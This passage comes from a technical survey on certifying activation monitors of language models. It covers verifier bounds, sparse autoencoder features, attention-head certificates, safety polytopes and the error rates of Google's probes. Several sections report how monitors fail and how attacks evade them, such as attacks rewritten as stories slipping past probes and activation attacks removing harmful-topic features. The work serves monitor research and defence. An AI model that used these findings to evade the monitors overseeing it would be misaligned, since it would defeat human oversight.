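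*Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) encodes sparsemax attention exactly. Binary variables represent the linear pieces, as they do for ReLU networks, but the products in attention require quadratic constraints, which make the problem much harder to solve. The networks, which were trained to warn when a car is leaving its lane, had about 1,600 neurons and 14 × 10 inputs. The paper's heuristics made solving roughly ten times faster, yet some of the 60 test inputs still took more than an hour. The paper concludes that the transformer was less robust than an ordinary network, though it was less robust on only 32 of the inputs and more robust on 26, with two ties.

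Branch and bound also works for attention, but less efficiently than for ReLU. Splitting a ReLU neuron's input range at zero removes all of its error, because the function is affine on each side. No split does this for a product xy. Splitting the range of x in half halves the average gap between xy and its linear bounds, and each further split halves it again without ever reaching zero. If the true maximum is close to the monitor's threshold, the verifier may need many splits.

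Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of two vision transformers from the yearly verification competition. Both classify 32 × 32-pixel CIFAR-10 photographs. One has two layers and cuts each image into four patches, and the other has three layers and uses sixteen. The α,β-CROWN team designed both to be shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. The team also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which divides by numbers fixed after training and is therefore affine. The two models classify 59.78% and 62.21% of test images correctly.

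The task is to prove, within 100 seconds, that the label stays the same when each colour value changes by up to 1/255. The designers removed images that a simple CROWN-like method could verify and images on which an attack succeeded, then kept 100 at random for each model. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of these 200 properties, and ACT reported proving all 200. The lack of counterexamples is weak support for ACT's proofs, since the designers had removed the images with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues caution that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

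These models have at most sixteen patches and three layers, and pixel values may change by no more than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. Even so, the best verifier left more than a third of the properties unproved.

### Prompts of any length

Most transformer verifiers assume a fixed number of tokens, so their proofs cover replacing a word but not adding or deleting one. The assumption holds for an image classifier, which always gets the same number of patches, but a user can make a prompt longer or shorter. Deleting a word also moves every later word to a new position, which changes the vectors the model computes for them.

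*A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) handles such edits by rewriting attention as a step-by-step calculation. One recursion keeps a running total of the exponentials of the scores, and a second keeps the weighted average of the values so far. The verifier can then bound one step at a time without storing every earlier key and value. To handle shifted positions, the verifier adds the positional encoding only after fixing each word's final position.

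Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a one-layer sentiment classifier without layer normalisation. An attacker could duplicate up to two words and replace up to two with synonyms. With ordinary training, the verifier certified 9.06% of the test sentences. With training that penalised loose bounds, it certified 64.80%, and accuracy on unedited sentences fell only from 79.90% to 79.19%. Because the set of edits is finite, they could also try every one. The model trained with the penalty classified 72.71% of the sentences correctly under all edits, about eight percentage points more than the verifier certified.

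A complete transformer's residual stream can be bounded for every possible prompt, of any length. RMSNorm limits the norm of the vector that enters each block, which bounds the values in each attention head and the input to each MLP. An attention head averages its values, and the average stays within the same bounds however many tokens it includes. The MLP's output is bounded because its input is. A verifier can therefore add up the largest possible contribution of every block to get a finite range for the residual stream. This range assumes that all blocks reach their extremes together, so it is probably too wide to exclude any flagged region of practical interest.

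Recurrent models offer a better chance of useful bounds. They read text one token at a time and store what they have read in a state of fixed size. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, a paper from November 2026, ask when interval bounds on this state remain informative however long the text becomes. In Mamba, a widely used recurrent design, each number in the state follows the rule

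hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

where the model computes aₜ, which lies between 0 and 1, and uₜ from the most recent tokens. If a is always 0.9 and u can be anything from −0.1 to 0.1, the interval for h grows towards −1 to 1 and never beyond, because 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. Real sequences of u can bring h arbitrarily close to these limits, so the interval isn't too wide. Xie and Alanwar prove that for layers of this type, intervals lose nothing from step to step, given the intervals for a and u. The loss in computing those two intervals remains.

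Some other recurrent designs rotate the state at each step, which makes interval bounds grow because an upright box around a rotated box is larger than the original. In one of the paper's examples, each step rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it to 85% of its length. The true state never exceeds 4.7 times the size of the inputs, but after 50 steps the interval bounds are about 23,000 times that size. Discs avoid this growth because they keep their shape when rotated. In LSTM and GRU networks, two older designs, the intervals became useless within a few dozen tokens.

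For Mamba-like layers, the paper derives certificates that hold when any number of copies of a given text are placed before a document, even if each copy has different small changes. The amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of copies. On ordinarily trained models, the method certified at most 0.5% of the test documents, even for tiny changes.

Training against the certificate helped in tests on film-review classification, where the permitted changes were synonym substitutions. A model based on minGRU, a simplified GRU design, reached 83.7% accuracy, and the certificate held for every number of copies on 72.2% of the documents. Mamba kept nearly all its certificates under the same training, but its accuracy fell below 78% in two of three runs.

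The developer has to apply the certificate during training, because training on short texts can hide the problem. In Mamba, a number in the state that fades slowly also takes in little at each step. With a = 0.9999 and u between −0.0001 and 0.0001, the interval for h reaches only ±0.05 after 512 tokens but approaches ±1 in the long run. A penalty computed on 512-token documents can therefore fall even if the long-run bound does not improve. Xie and Alanwar also limited how long the state could hold information, and the certified models then showed no trace of a document 4,096 words later.

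A guarantee for arbitrary preceding text is harder to obtain. When the context was a single neutral word repeated any number of times, the certificate covered 85.5% of documents for Mamba and 75.7% for the minGRU-type model, but it covered none when the context could be any mix of eight different tokens. These models have two layers and a width of 64, and none was pretrained. Large language models that use Mamba layers often combine them with attention, which the certificates do not cover.

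## Certificates obtained so far for the internals of language models

In 2026, researchers published the first bounds on internal parts of pretrained language models, including OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The bounds apply both to the features that interpretability tools extract from the activations and to the tokens that attention heads attend to. Their usefulness for certifying a monitor depends on which inputs they cover and what the proofs assume.

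### Input sets made from words

A proof about paraphrases has to start from a continuous set of vectors that contains them all, because there are too many to check one by one. If each of 20 words in a sentence has five acceptable variants, there are 5^20 possible sentences, or about 95 trillion.

In *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025), Chen, Ladner and colleagues put a box around the vector of each word in a sentence. They search for the largest box size at which a verifier can still prove that a classifier's output stays the same. If every word's synonyms lie inside its box, the proof covers all combinations of synonym substitutions.

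This works only if the synonyms lie very close together. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the word vectors separately, pulling related words together and pushing unrelated ones apart, and froze them before training the rest of the model. In a model that predicts salaries from census data, the vectors for "male" and "female" differed by at most 0.0003 in any coordinate. When this model had eight transformer blocks, the verifier proved for every sentence tested that swapping gendered words can't change the prediction. When it had ten, the verifier succeeded for only 20% of the sentences, although both versions are 88% accurate. For a three-block detector of toxic comments, it succeeded for 75%.

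A general language model has to distinguish "he" from "she", a difference that a salary model should ignore. In BERT-tiny, an ordinarily trained model with 4.4 million parameters, the embeddings of even the two closest tokens in the vocabulary differ by 0.030 in some coordinate. This is a hundred times the distance between "male" and "female" in the salary model.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* describes an input set that doesn't depend on special training. For each word, the set uses the convex hull of its synonyms' vectors (the smallest convex set containing them), and every word can vary independently. A verifier would still have to propagate this set through all the layers below the monitor.

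### How far a sparse autoencoder can stray from the model

Interpretability researchers often read activations through a sparse autoencoder. This is a network with one wide hidden layer, trained to rebuild an activation vector from a small number of active hidden neurons, called features. Researchers label each feature according to the texts that activate it. The autoencoder for GPT-2 turns a 768-dimensional vector h into 24,576 features,

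f = ReLU(Wh + p),

and rebuilds h as Vf + q. A transcoder works in the same way but imitates the output of an MLP block.

A monitor could raise a flag whenever feature i is on. The feature is on exactly when wᵢ·h + pᵢ is positive, where wᵢ is row i of W, so this monitor is a linear probe.

The features describe the model well only if the activation vector rebuilt from them stays close to the real one. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* measures the largest difference between the two in any coordinate, over a set H of activation vectors. An attack that searches H for large differences gives a lower bound on this maximum, and a zonotope-based verifier gives an upper bound.

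Carrying a zonotope through 24,576 neurons would take a lot of memory. However, H is a box, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range of every feature before the ReLU, which determines the slope and error of each neuron's relaxation. The program can then multiply V, the slopes and W into a single 768 × 768 matrix, which takes about 32 times less computation than the direct method. A typical check took 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

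At layer 1 of GPT-2, the typical proved gap for the autoencoder is below 1. The gap grows in later layers and is generally larger for transcoders, which imitate a computation rather than copy a vector. The lower bounds from attacks also grow, so the verifier's looseness explains only part of the increase.

The paper then retrains the autoencoder at layer 6, adding a penalty on the size of the error set that the verifier computes. This certified training cut the median proved gap by about 90%, to 50.5, but the gap still exceeded 872 for a quarter of the test sentences. The boxes have a median radius of 0.69 in their widest coordinate, so for a typical sentence the proof allows the rebuilt vector to be off by 50 somewhere while the real activations vary by less than 1.

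The paper also tested boxes with the same radius in every coordinate. These are the median proved gaps at layer 6:

| Radius of the box | Original autoencoder | Retrained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

Retraining improves the bound for wide boxes but worsens it for the narrowest ones, probably because the retrained autoencoder is less accurate on unchanged sentences.

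### Which features can switch on

The same boxes show whether a feature can switch on at all. Over a box with centre c and radius rⱼ in coordinate j, the highest value of wᵢ·h + pᵢ is

wᵢ·c + pᵢ + Σⱼ |wᵢⱼ|rⱼ.

If this is negative, feature i is off throughout the box. In the original autoencoder, an average of 74 features are on for the unchanged sentence, and 8,433 are on somewhere in the box. The remaining 16,000 or so are provably off everywhere in it. A monitor on one of these features therefore flags no vector in the box, which is the type of statement required for a certificate. The proof takes one line of arithmetic per feature and doesn't use activation regions. It is harder to show that real inputs stay inside the box.

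Proving that a feature stays among the strongest is much harder. A feature is certain to remain in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible value. Even after retraining, only two or three of the top 20 features pass this test. The paper attributes this mainly to GPT-2, which changes its predicted next token for 21% of the paraphrases that replace a single word with a synonym. If the model computes something different for a paraphrase, the features should change. But the boxes also contain many vectors that no paraphrase produces, and these could account for some of the failures.

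The same doubt applies to the paper's main example, a request to Gemma 2 2B about how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment. At the word "culture", four of the eight strongest features concern biological topics such as mould growth and cell processes. An attack removed all four from the top eight by searching a continuous set built around the activations of paraphrases, such as one with "somebody" in place of "someone". The vector it found might therefore not come from any sentence.

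Some autoencoders are harder to verify because of how they select features. The one for Llama 3.2 1B keeps only the 32 strongest of 131,072 features. When the paraphrases changed one word, the verifier couldn't determine whether 5,336 of the features at layer 1 were in the top 32. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, the verifier could determine this for only 35 features. The median proved gap was 0.225 for one-word changes and 1.935 for full rephrasings, while attacks found gaps of 0.055 and 0.187, respectively.

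### Sampled boxes and a plan to connect the layers

The boxes in these experiments come from samples. For each of 200 test sentences, the researchers ran a set of paraphrases through the model, recorded the activations at one target word and used the range of each coordinate to define the box. The box contains the activations of the paraphrases they tried, but those of another paraphrase may fall outside it. Cheng and colleagues built their set of activations for Audi's driving network in the same way, but they used a run-time monitor to check that the activations of each new input stayed inside it. The language-model experiments have no such check, and their proofs apply to a prompt only if its activations lie in the box.

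*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes to close this gap one block at a time. Each block has a box of input activations, and the first box contains all the word vectors in X. For each block, the verifier bounds the output over that block's box and checks that the bounds fit inside the next box. If they fit at every block, the activations of every input in X stay in the boxes, and the proofs at each layer apply to real prompts. If the bounds don't fit, the developer can give the verifier more time, enlarge the next box or retrain the block.

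At layer 6 of GPT-2, the box is about five times too small for the plan. Enlarging it would make the bounds much worse. The median gap for the retrained autoencoder rises from 94.6 to 18,102 when the radius grows fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5. The plan also needs a box for every token that the attention heads read, but the experiments cover only one token per sentence.

### Which token an attention head reads

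*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* studies the weights that attention heads give to tokens. It tries to prove that, across a set of inputs, the same token always gets the most weight, certain tokens together get at least a given share, or the spread of the weights stays within limits. The set usually comes from a single short prompt, with every coordinate of every token vector allowed to change by a small amount.

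The bounds take into account that a head's weights sum to 1, which the paper calls the simplex constraint. Suppose a verifier has found that three weights lie in these ranges:

s₁ from 0.5 to 0.7, s₂ from 0.3 to 0.5, and s₃ from 0.2 to 0.4.

Taken separately, the ranges allow s₁ and s₂ to both equal 0.5, so they don't prove that the first token gets the most weight. But s₁ and s₃ together are at least 0.7, which leaves at most 0.3 for s₂, so the first token leads by at least 0.2. The lower limits in this example already sum to 1, so only one combination is possible, but the argument also works when the limits are looser. If s₁ could fall to 0.45 and s₂ to 0.25, s₂ would be at most 0.35, and the first token would lead by at least 0.1.

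To prove which token gets the most weight, the verifier can skip the softmax, because softmax preserves the order of the scores. It only has to show that no other token's score exceeds that token's. The paper keeps the products of queries and keys exact by using polynomial zonotopes, which allow a zonotope's variables to be multiplied together.

This settles the earlier circle example in which the intervals for the two scores overlapped. If a = (3 + ε/2, 0), where ε lies between −1 and 1, the score of b minus the score of a is

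−3 − 2ε − ε²/4.

The second term is at most 2 and the third at most 0, so the difference is at most −1, and a always gets the most weight.

The paper uses this method to re-examine two heads in GPT-2's first layer, 0.1 and 0.10 (layer number, then head number, both counted from zero). Earlier research had classified them as duplicate-token heads, which attend to a previous occurrence of the current word. The paper tests whether the verifier can prove, on 60 prompts that repeat a name, that small changes leave each head's top token the same.

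| Largest change per coordinate | Head 0.10 | Head 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 100% | 1.7% |
| 0.001 | 95% | 0% |
| 0.002 | 0% | 0% |

Looking at single inputs would reveal some of this difference, contrary to what the paper says, because on the unchanged prompts head 0.10 behaves as expected in all 60 cases and head 0.1 in only 36. The certificates also show that head 0.1 is fragile even where it behaves as expected.

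For later layers, the method replaces all the earlier ones with a linear approximation around the original prompt, plus a remainder meant to cover the error. The next table shows how often the method certified the top token. The ceiling on this rate is the share of cases where an attack failed to change the top token.

| Model | Attention layer | Largest change | Certified | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
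| BERT-tiny (4.4 million parameters) | second | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2 (124 million) | first | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 | second | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 | third | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-2 medium (355 million) | second | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | second | 0.001 | 13.5% | 83.1% |

The samples are small. The results for GPT-2 medium come from three prompts, which took about 45 minutes each, and those for GPT-2's third layer come from one. Much of the gap between the certified share and the ceiling exists because the program keeps only 128 directions of change in its linear approximation, out of 6,144 for GPT-2 and 8,192 for GPT-2 medium, and moves the rest into the remainder.

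The allowed changes are also tiny. In BERT-tiny, a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance between the two closest tokens. An input set this small contains only one text, the original prompt, so a proof for it rules out certain attacks that alter the vectors directly but doesn't cover any change of wording.

One experiment used sets that each contain five paraphrases of equal length and are up to 3,500 times as wide as the small boxes. For three such sets, the method certified the top token in BERT-tiny's first layer in 43% to 57% of cases for one attention head and 0% to 57% for the other.

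### Why the results for later layers are not proofs

For the linear approximation to be sound, the remainder must be at least as large as the worst error anywhere in the input set. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* estimates the remainder from 30 sampled points by taking the largest variation in the derivatives among them, adding an allowance, and multiplying the result by a safety factor. The input set for GPT-2 has 6,144 dimensions, so 30 points can easily miss the point where the error is largest. Sampling therefore doesn't give the upper limit on the maximum error that a certificate needs, only a lower limit.

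In an early version of the work, the method used a factor of 1.5 and certified two of GPT-2's next-token predictions that an attack then changed. The researchers raised the factor to 2 for these tests, and the attack found no more false certificates. This is weak evidence that a factor of 2 is large enough, because they chose it using the same 50 prompts. Even if the attack had found no false certificates on 50 new prompts, that result would be consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%.

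The paper argues that the estimate is safe because it never exceeds 1.33% of a proven upper bound on the error. This reasoning is wrong, because an estimate far below a valid upper bound may also be below the true error. Using the proven bound instead would make the remainder at least 75 times as large, and probably few of the certificates would still hold.

Some of the published figures also contradict each other. A sound verifier can't certify a case that an attack has broken, so the share of cases the attack fails to break is a ceiling on the share that can be certified. In GPT-2's first layer, with changes of up to 0.005, this ceiling is 44.8% of cases for the property about the share of weight on a chosen token, yet the method certified 85.4%. Unless the attack and the verifier tested different cases, at least 40% of all cases were falsely certified. The figures for the top token in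 a four-layer toy model also conflict, with 85% certified against a ceiling of 80%.

The results on the top token in the first layer, including those for heads 0.1 and 0.10, use formulas instead of a sampled remainder. Where the paper reports a ceiling for these results, the certified share never exceeds it.

### A circuit rebuilt so that a solver can check it

Another approach is to change the model until exact verification becomes easy. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) does this for the small task of choosing whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark.

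Somani trained a model of GPT-2's size with sparsemax attention and leaky ReLUs, then removed its normalisation steps through further training, with almost no loss of accuracy. Somani next isolated a circuit, the part of the network that performs the task. It consists of the token vectors, the first MLP block and one attention head, which feeds the output scores. Somani replaced the head's queries and keys with a short program that selects tokens by identity and position, and retrained only the matrices that carry the selected information.

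For any one prompt, the program's selection is now fixed, and so is the on/off state of every MLP neuron. The circuit therefore collapses to exact numbers, just as a ReLU network collapses to one affine map inside an activation region. In 67 seconds, a program using exact fractions proved four properties for a list of 1,280 prompts:

- The circuit always chooses the same quotation mark as a simple reference program.
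- Changing irrelevant content doesn't affect the choice.
- Each of the circuit's three connections is necessary, because removing it changes the choice for 640 prompts.
- The choice stays the same if every coordinate of the final residual stream changes by up to 0.01.

Somani acknowledges that running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would be enough to check the first property. The last property covers infinitely many vectors, but its proof is a single comparison because only an affine map follows the final stream. If u and v are the weight vectors for the two quotation marks, the correct mark's lead must exceed 0.01 times the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries of u and v.

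The proof applies to the rebuilt circuit, but the complete model doesn't depend on that circuit. When Somani disabled the selected head and a second head in the original model, the model still chose correctly for 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it must have another way to compute the answer. A monitor that covered only the verified circuit could miss this other computation.

Attempts to find an exact circuit without rebuilding the model were less successful. On a similar bracket task, one circuit was correct on every prompt used to select it but on only 247 of 256 new prompts. A later circuit was correct on all 512 new prompts, but it included all 144 of the model's attention heads.

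### Bounding outputs without looking inside

Verifiers can handle much larger models if they check one prompt at a time and leave out the activations. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) bound the probability that a model's response to a given prompt passes a fixed check, such as a toxicity classifier. They tested the method on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

The program builds a tree of partial responses. The probability of each one is the product of the model's probabilities for its tokens. At every step, the program takes the most probable response that it hasn't yet extended or checked. If that response is complete, the program applies the check. Otherwise, it extends the response by every possible next token. If responses with a total probability of 60% have passed and 15% have failed, the true probability of passing lies between 60% and 85%. Apart from rounding,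 these bounds are valid no matter when the program stops.

Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the model fails the check with probability above 10%. They tested 300 prompts that combine requests with system prompts designed to elicit harmful text, and limited responses in the toxicity test to 32 tokens. For Llama 3.3 70B, the program proved 279 prompts risky and one safe, leaving 20 undecided. For Qwen3-4B, it proved 54 risky and 142 safe. Each prompt took about two minutes on average. Longer responses would take more time because the tree grows with their length.

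This method scales because it runs the model on particular token sequences instead of analyzing a whole set of inputs at once, so the number of activation regions and the products inside attention don't limit it. However, it can show that a set of prompts is safe only by checking each one.

The method could be adapted to a monitor, although Wadhwa and colleagues don't try this. For a fixed prompt, the response determines the activations, so the check could be whether the monitor flags them. The program would then bound the probability that the monitor flags something while the model answers that prompt.

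### The distance to a certificate for a current model

A developer can already determine how a monitor behaves on every prompt in a list short enough to run, by computing the activations for each prompt directly. With a vocabulary of 50,000, changing any one token of a 20-token prompt gives about a million variants, which is few enough to run. Changing any two gives almost 500 billion, so a verifier would be needed at about this point.

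None of the methods above can certify a monitor of a current model's activations. The bounds on sparse autoencoders apply to boxes that may not contain all the paraphrases. The linear approximation extends to GPT-2's output, but its remainder is estimated from samples, and it covers only changes that would be too small to replace even one token in BERT-tiny. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, has about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and 32 blocks instead of 12, and it accepts prompts of more than 100,000 tokens. Only the bound from normalisation covers every prompt at every layer, and it is probably too wide to be useful.

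## Whether a flagged region matches the behaviour it stands for

A verifier receives the flagged region F as a list of inequalities. It never uses the developer's label for F, such as "deception" or "request for a cyberattack", so it can't check whether the label is right. Premise 6 requires F to match the labelled behaviour. The match fails if harmful behaviour produces activations outside F, or if harmless inputs produce activations inside it.

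The earlier two-neuron network, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), illustrates both errors. Its monitor flags an input when h₁ + h₂ exceeds a threshold. Suppose the network behaves harmfully exactly when h₁ exceeds 1.5, but the developer doesn't know this. The percentages below are shares of the input square's area.

| Threshold | Inputs flagged | Harmful inputs missed | Flagged inputs that are harmless |
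|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0% | 100% | none flagged |
| 1.9 | 2.6% | 80% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 0% | 78% |

With threshold 2.5, a verifier correctly proves that no input in the square triggers the flag, yet the input (1, 1) gives h₁ = 2 and is harmful. With threshold 1.5, the monitor flags every harmful input, so a proof that the flag is unreachable would rule out harm. But no such proof is possible for some harmless input sets. For example, if x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1 and x₂ between −0.2 and 0.2, h₁ never exceeds 1.2, but the monitor flags every input in the set.

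### The polytope lens

Many interpretability researchers assume that a model represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and linear probes rely on this assumption. Black and colleagues argue that it neglects the network's nonlinear functions. When they multiplied a hidden layer's activations in an image classifier by a constant, the direction stayed the same, but neurons in later layers switched on or off and the predicted class sometimes changed, for example from cougar to cheetah.

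"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" proposes groups of neighbouring polyhedra as the basic unit of meaning in a network. Crossing a boundary usually switches only one neuron on or off, so neighbouring polyhedra tend to have similar affine maps. The paper tests three predictions of this view on the image classifier InceptionV1 and on GPT-2.

They first predicted that small regions of activation space have a single meaning, even where a direction has several. They grouped activation vectors with a clustering algorithm, and most clusters had one recognisable subject, such as a type of animal in InceptionV1 or DNA sequences in GPT-2. Clustering only the on/off patterns produced similar results. In GPT-2, one cluster from an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one from a later layer contained different terms for the patients in medical trials. However, the 64 directions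 they extracted from a layer of GPT-2 by a standard method also mostly had one meaning each.

The second prediction was that more boundaries lie between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The density of boundaries between two images was measured as the number of neurons whose on/off state differs between them, divided by the distance between their activation vectors. In the trained network, the density was a few percent higher for images of different classes, a difference far too consistent to be chance. The difference grew towards the output and was absent in an untrained network.

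The third prediction was that scaling an activation vector changes the predicted class where the vector crosses many boundaries. The evidence only partly supports this. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the original vector and the origin, but the class also changed when Black and colleagues scaled the vector up into areas with few boundaries. They say they are "not sure" whether the lens is worth its added complexity.

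In an online discussion of the work, one commenter doubted that the clusters support the polytope lens. Similar inputs may have similar activation vectors, which would produce meaningful clusters whether or not polytopes matter. A stronger test would take one direction with several meanings and check whether each meaning occupies its own interval along that direction.

The commenter also pointed out that a transformer rescales the residual stream before each block reads it. Rescaling preserves a vector's direction but can move it into another polyhedron, so the commenter argued that training should favour meaningful directions. The researchers found this reasonable, but replied that a network's directions and polyhedra can both be meaningful. If every boundary passes through the origin, each polyhedron is a cone, and rescaling never moves a vector out of it. They added that every layer is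 still nonlinear, so an explanation of the network has to account for the nonlinearity somewhere. The commenter answered that the directions view can already do this by reading directions after each nonlinear function and treating the function as a step that turns one set of meaningful directions into another.

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran et al., 2026).

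A certificate doesn't depend on the outcome of this debate, because the verifier can use the network's polyhedra to calculate which activations are reachable even if the polyhedra don't correspond to concepts. F does have to stand for a behaviour, and a single inequality may describe it if concepts are directions, while several lists of inequalities can describe it if concepts are groups of polyhedra. Experiments are needed to find out how well either description matches real behaviour.

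### Detecting toxic text from MLP regions

In *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2024) tested whether toxic text can be detected from the regions its tokens fall into. For each token and each MLP block, they computed the average sign of the neurons' pre-activations, which depends on how many neurons are on, and the distance to the nearest region boundary. They summarised the first quantity over all tokens by its mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation, and the second by its mean, minimum and standard deviation. This gives seven numbers per layer, or 224 for the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B, however long the text is.

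They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A linear classifier on all 224 features reached 99.18%, compared with 82.08% for the best of six existing toxicity classifiers. A more flexible classifier using features from only the first three layers reached 94.68% according to the results table, but 95.68% according to the paper's text.

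The test set may have made the task easier than it sounds. The researchers created many of the toxic examples by inserting a toxic sentence at a random place in an ordinary document, so a classifier could rely partly on the abrupt change of subject. They also trained their own classifiers on this dataset but apparently used the existing classifiers as downloaded. On unaltered Wikipedia comments, a flexible classifier using the same features and the full training set reached 99.88%, above the 98.85% that won a public competition. A linear classifier using those features and a tenth of the labels averaged 86.30%.

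A monitor that used these features would be awkward to certify, even though they come from polyhedral regions. The average sign jumps whenever a neuron switches, and the standard deviations contain squares and square roots, so a linear classifier on the features doesn't flag a linear region of activation space. Nobody appears to have published a direct follow-up, and later detectors mostly use the activation vectors themselves.

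### Learning a polytope of safe activations

Another approach is to learn the flagged region directly in a form that a verifier can use. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, pass a model's activation vector h through a small learned layer with a ReLU to get a vector z. They call h safe if

φₖ·z ≤ ξₖ for every k from 1 to K,

where training sets the weight vectors φₖ and the thresholds ξₖ. The safe vectors z form a polyhedron, which the paper calls a safety polytope, and F is everything outside it. A verifier could treat the small layer as one more layer of the network and check the K inequalities one at a time.

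The training data are texts labelled safe or unsafe. The program penalises a safe text unless it satisfies every inequality by a margin, and an unsafe text unless it violates one assigned inequality by the same margin. The labels don't distinguish types of harm, but individual inequalities specialised. In texts about child abuse, for example, one responded mainly to bullying and another to kidnapping.

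The system can also steer the model. When an activation vector lies outside the polytope, the system searches for a small change that moves it back inside before the model generates its next token. The table compares the polytope's accuracy with that of an ordinary neural network (MLP) of the same size, and gives the average success rate across nine types of attack with and without steering.

| Model | Polytope accuracy | MLP accuracy | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, steering |
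|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 91.24% | 97.28% | 12.92% | 0.26% |
| Ministral 8B | 90.82% | 92.90% | 55.77% | 3.25% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 83.96% | 87.56% | 27.57% | 11.81% |

The polytope is two to six percentage points less accurate than the MLP. Steering greatly reduces attack success, but Chen and colleagues report that Ministral often produced incoherent text under attack, which may account for some of its improvement. Perfect steering would keep every activation at that layer out of F, so the flag would be unreachable by design. Attacks on Qwen2 still succeeded 11.81% of the time. Because the steering is approximate, these successes could come from activations that stayed outside the polytope or from harmful behaviour inside it.

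In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) trained a separate polytope for each of 14 types of harm, using features from a sparse autoencoder. On Qwen3.5-9B, two inequalities were enough for 12 of the types, with accuracies of about 95% to 99%. A single polytope with 36 inequalities for all types flagged 6.8% of the safe texts and missed 5.2% of the unsafe ones. Replacing the flat boundaries with cones raised overall accuracy from 94.0% to 95.6%. A verifier for linear inequalities can't handle cones exactly, but the paper attributes the polytope's lower score to weight vectors of unequal length, which a developer could correct while keeping the boundaries flat.

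These accuracies come from texts similar to the training data. In a separate test with 482 prompts, adding a polytope to Qwen2 1.5B raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4% to 84.1% and lowered the share of helpful prompts allowed from 96.5% to 89.3%. The polytope therefore stopped only about a tenth of the harmful prompts that the model alone had let through.

### Error rates of Google's probes

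Kramár and colleagues deliberately tested the probes they developed for Gemini on data that differed from the training data, so their results give a better idea of how monitors perform in practice. They set each probe's threshold to keep false alarms on ordinary prompts rare, which meant missing more attacks. The table gives error rates for four probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to classify the same requests.

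| Monitor | False alarms: coding prompts | False alarms: harmless security questions | Missed: short attacks | Missed: attacks in long prompts | Missed: attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.05% | 11.41% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.07% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 43.39% |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
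| Highest-value probe | 0.5% | 12.75% | 8.12% | 1.73% | 22.97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% |

The rolling-window probe, which the researchers selected for further experiments, averages its scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. An attack in one paragraph of a very long prompt therefore still stands out. But the probe missed 42% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. People who adapt their inputs to a monitor can generally evade it.

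Even a small false-alarm rate matters when attacks are rare. If 100 of a million prompts are attacks and the rest are ordinary coding requests, the rolling-window probe would catch about 91 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms. A verifier that searched a set of ordinary prompts for ones that fall in the flagged region F would probably find many, nearly all of them harmless.

The linear probe is the easiest of the four to certify but the least accurate overall. Accuracy and verifiability conflict less than this suggests, because the more accurate highest-value probe also has a flagged region that is a union of polyhedra. It passes each token's activations through a small ReLU network with several outputs, takes the highest value of each output over all tokens and adds these up, and all these operations are piecewise linear. Its overall test error was slightly lower than the rolling-window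 probe's, but the researchers preferred the rolling-window probe because its results varied less between training runs.

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classifies clear cases itself and passes uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to the larger model. The combination had a lower error rate than either part alone. A developer of such a system could try to prove that no attack in X scores low enough for the probe to dismiss it. The proof would guarantee that the probe flags each attack in X or passes it to the larger model, but it wouldn't cover the larger model's answer.

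### Monitors that follow the model's own refusals

Many models already refuse harmful requests, so a monitor is most useful if it catches the harmful requests that the model would answer. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar tested whether monitors do this in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (October 2026), using 15 models, 38 ways of reading their activations and 2,248 reworded requests. Some harmful requests were written in slang or included a persuasive justification, and some harmless ones contained alarming words.

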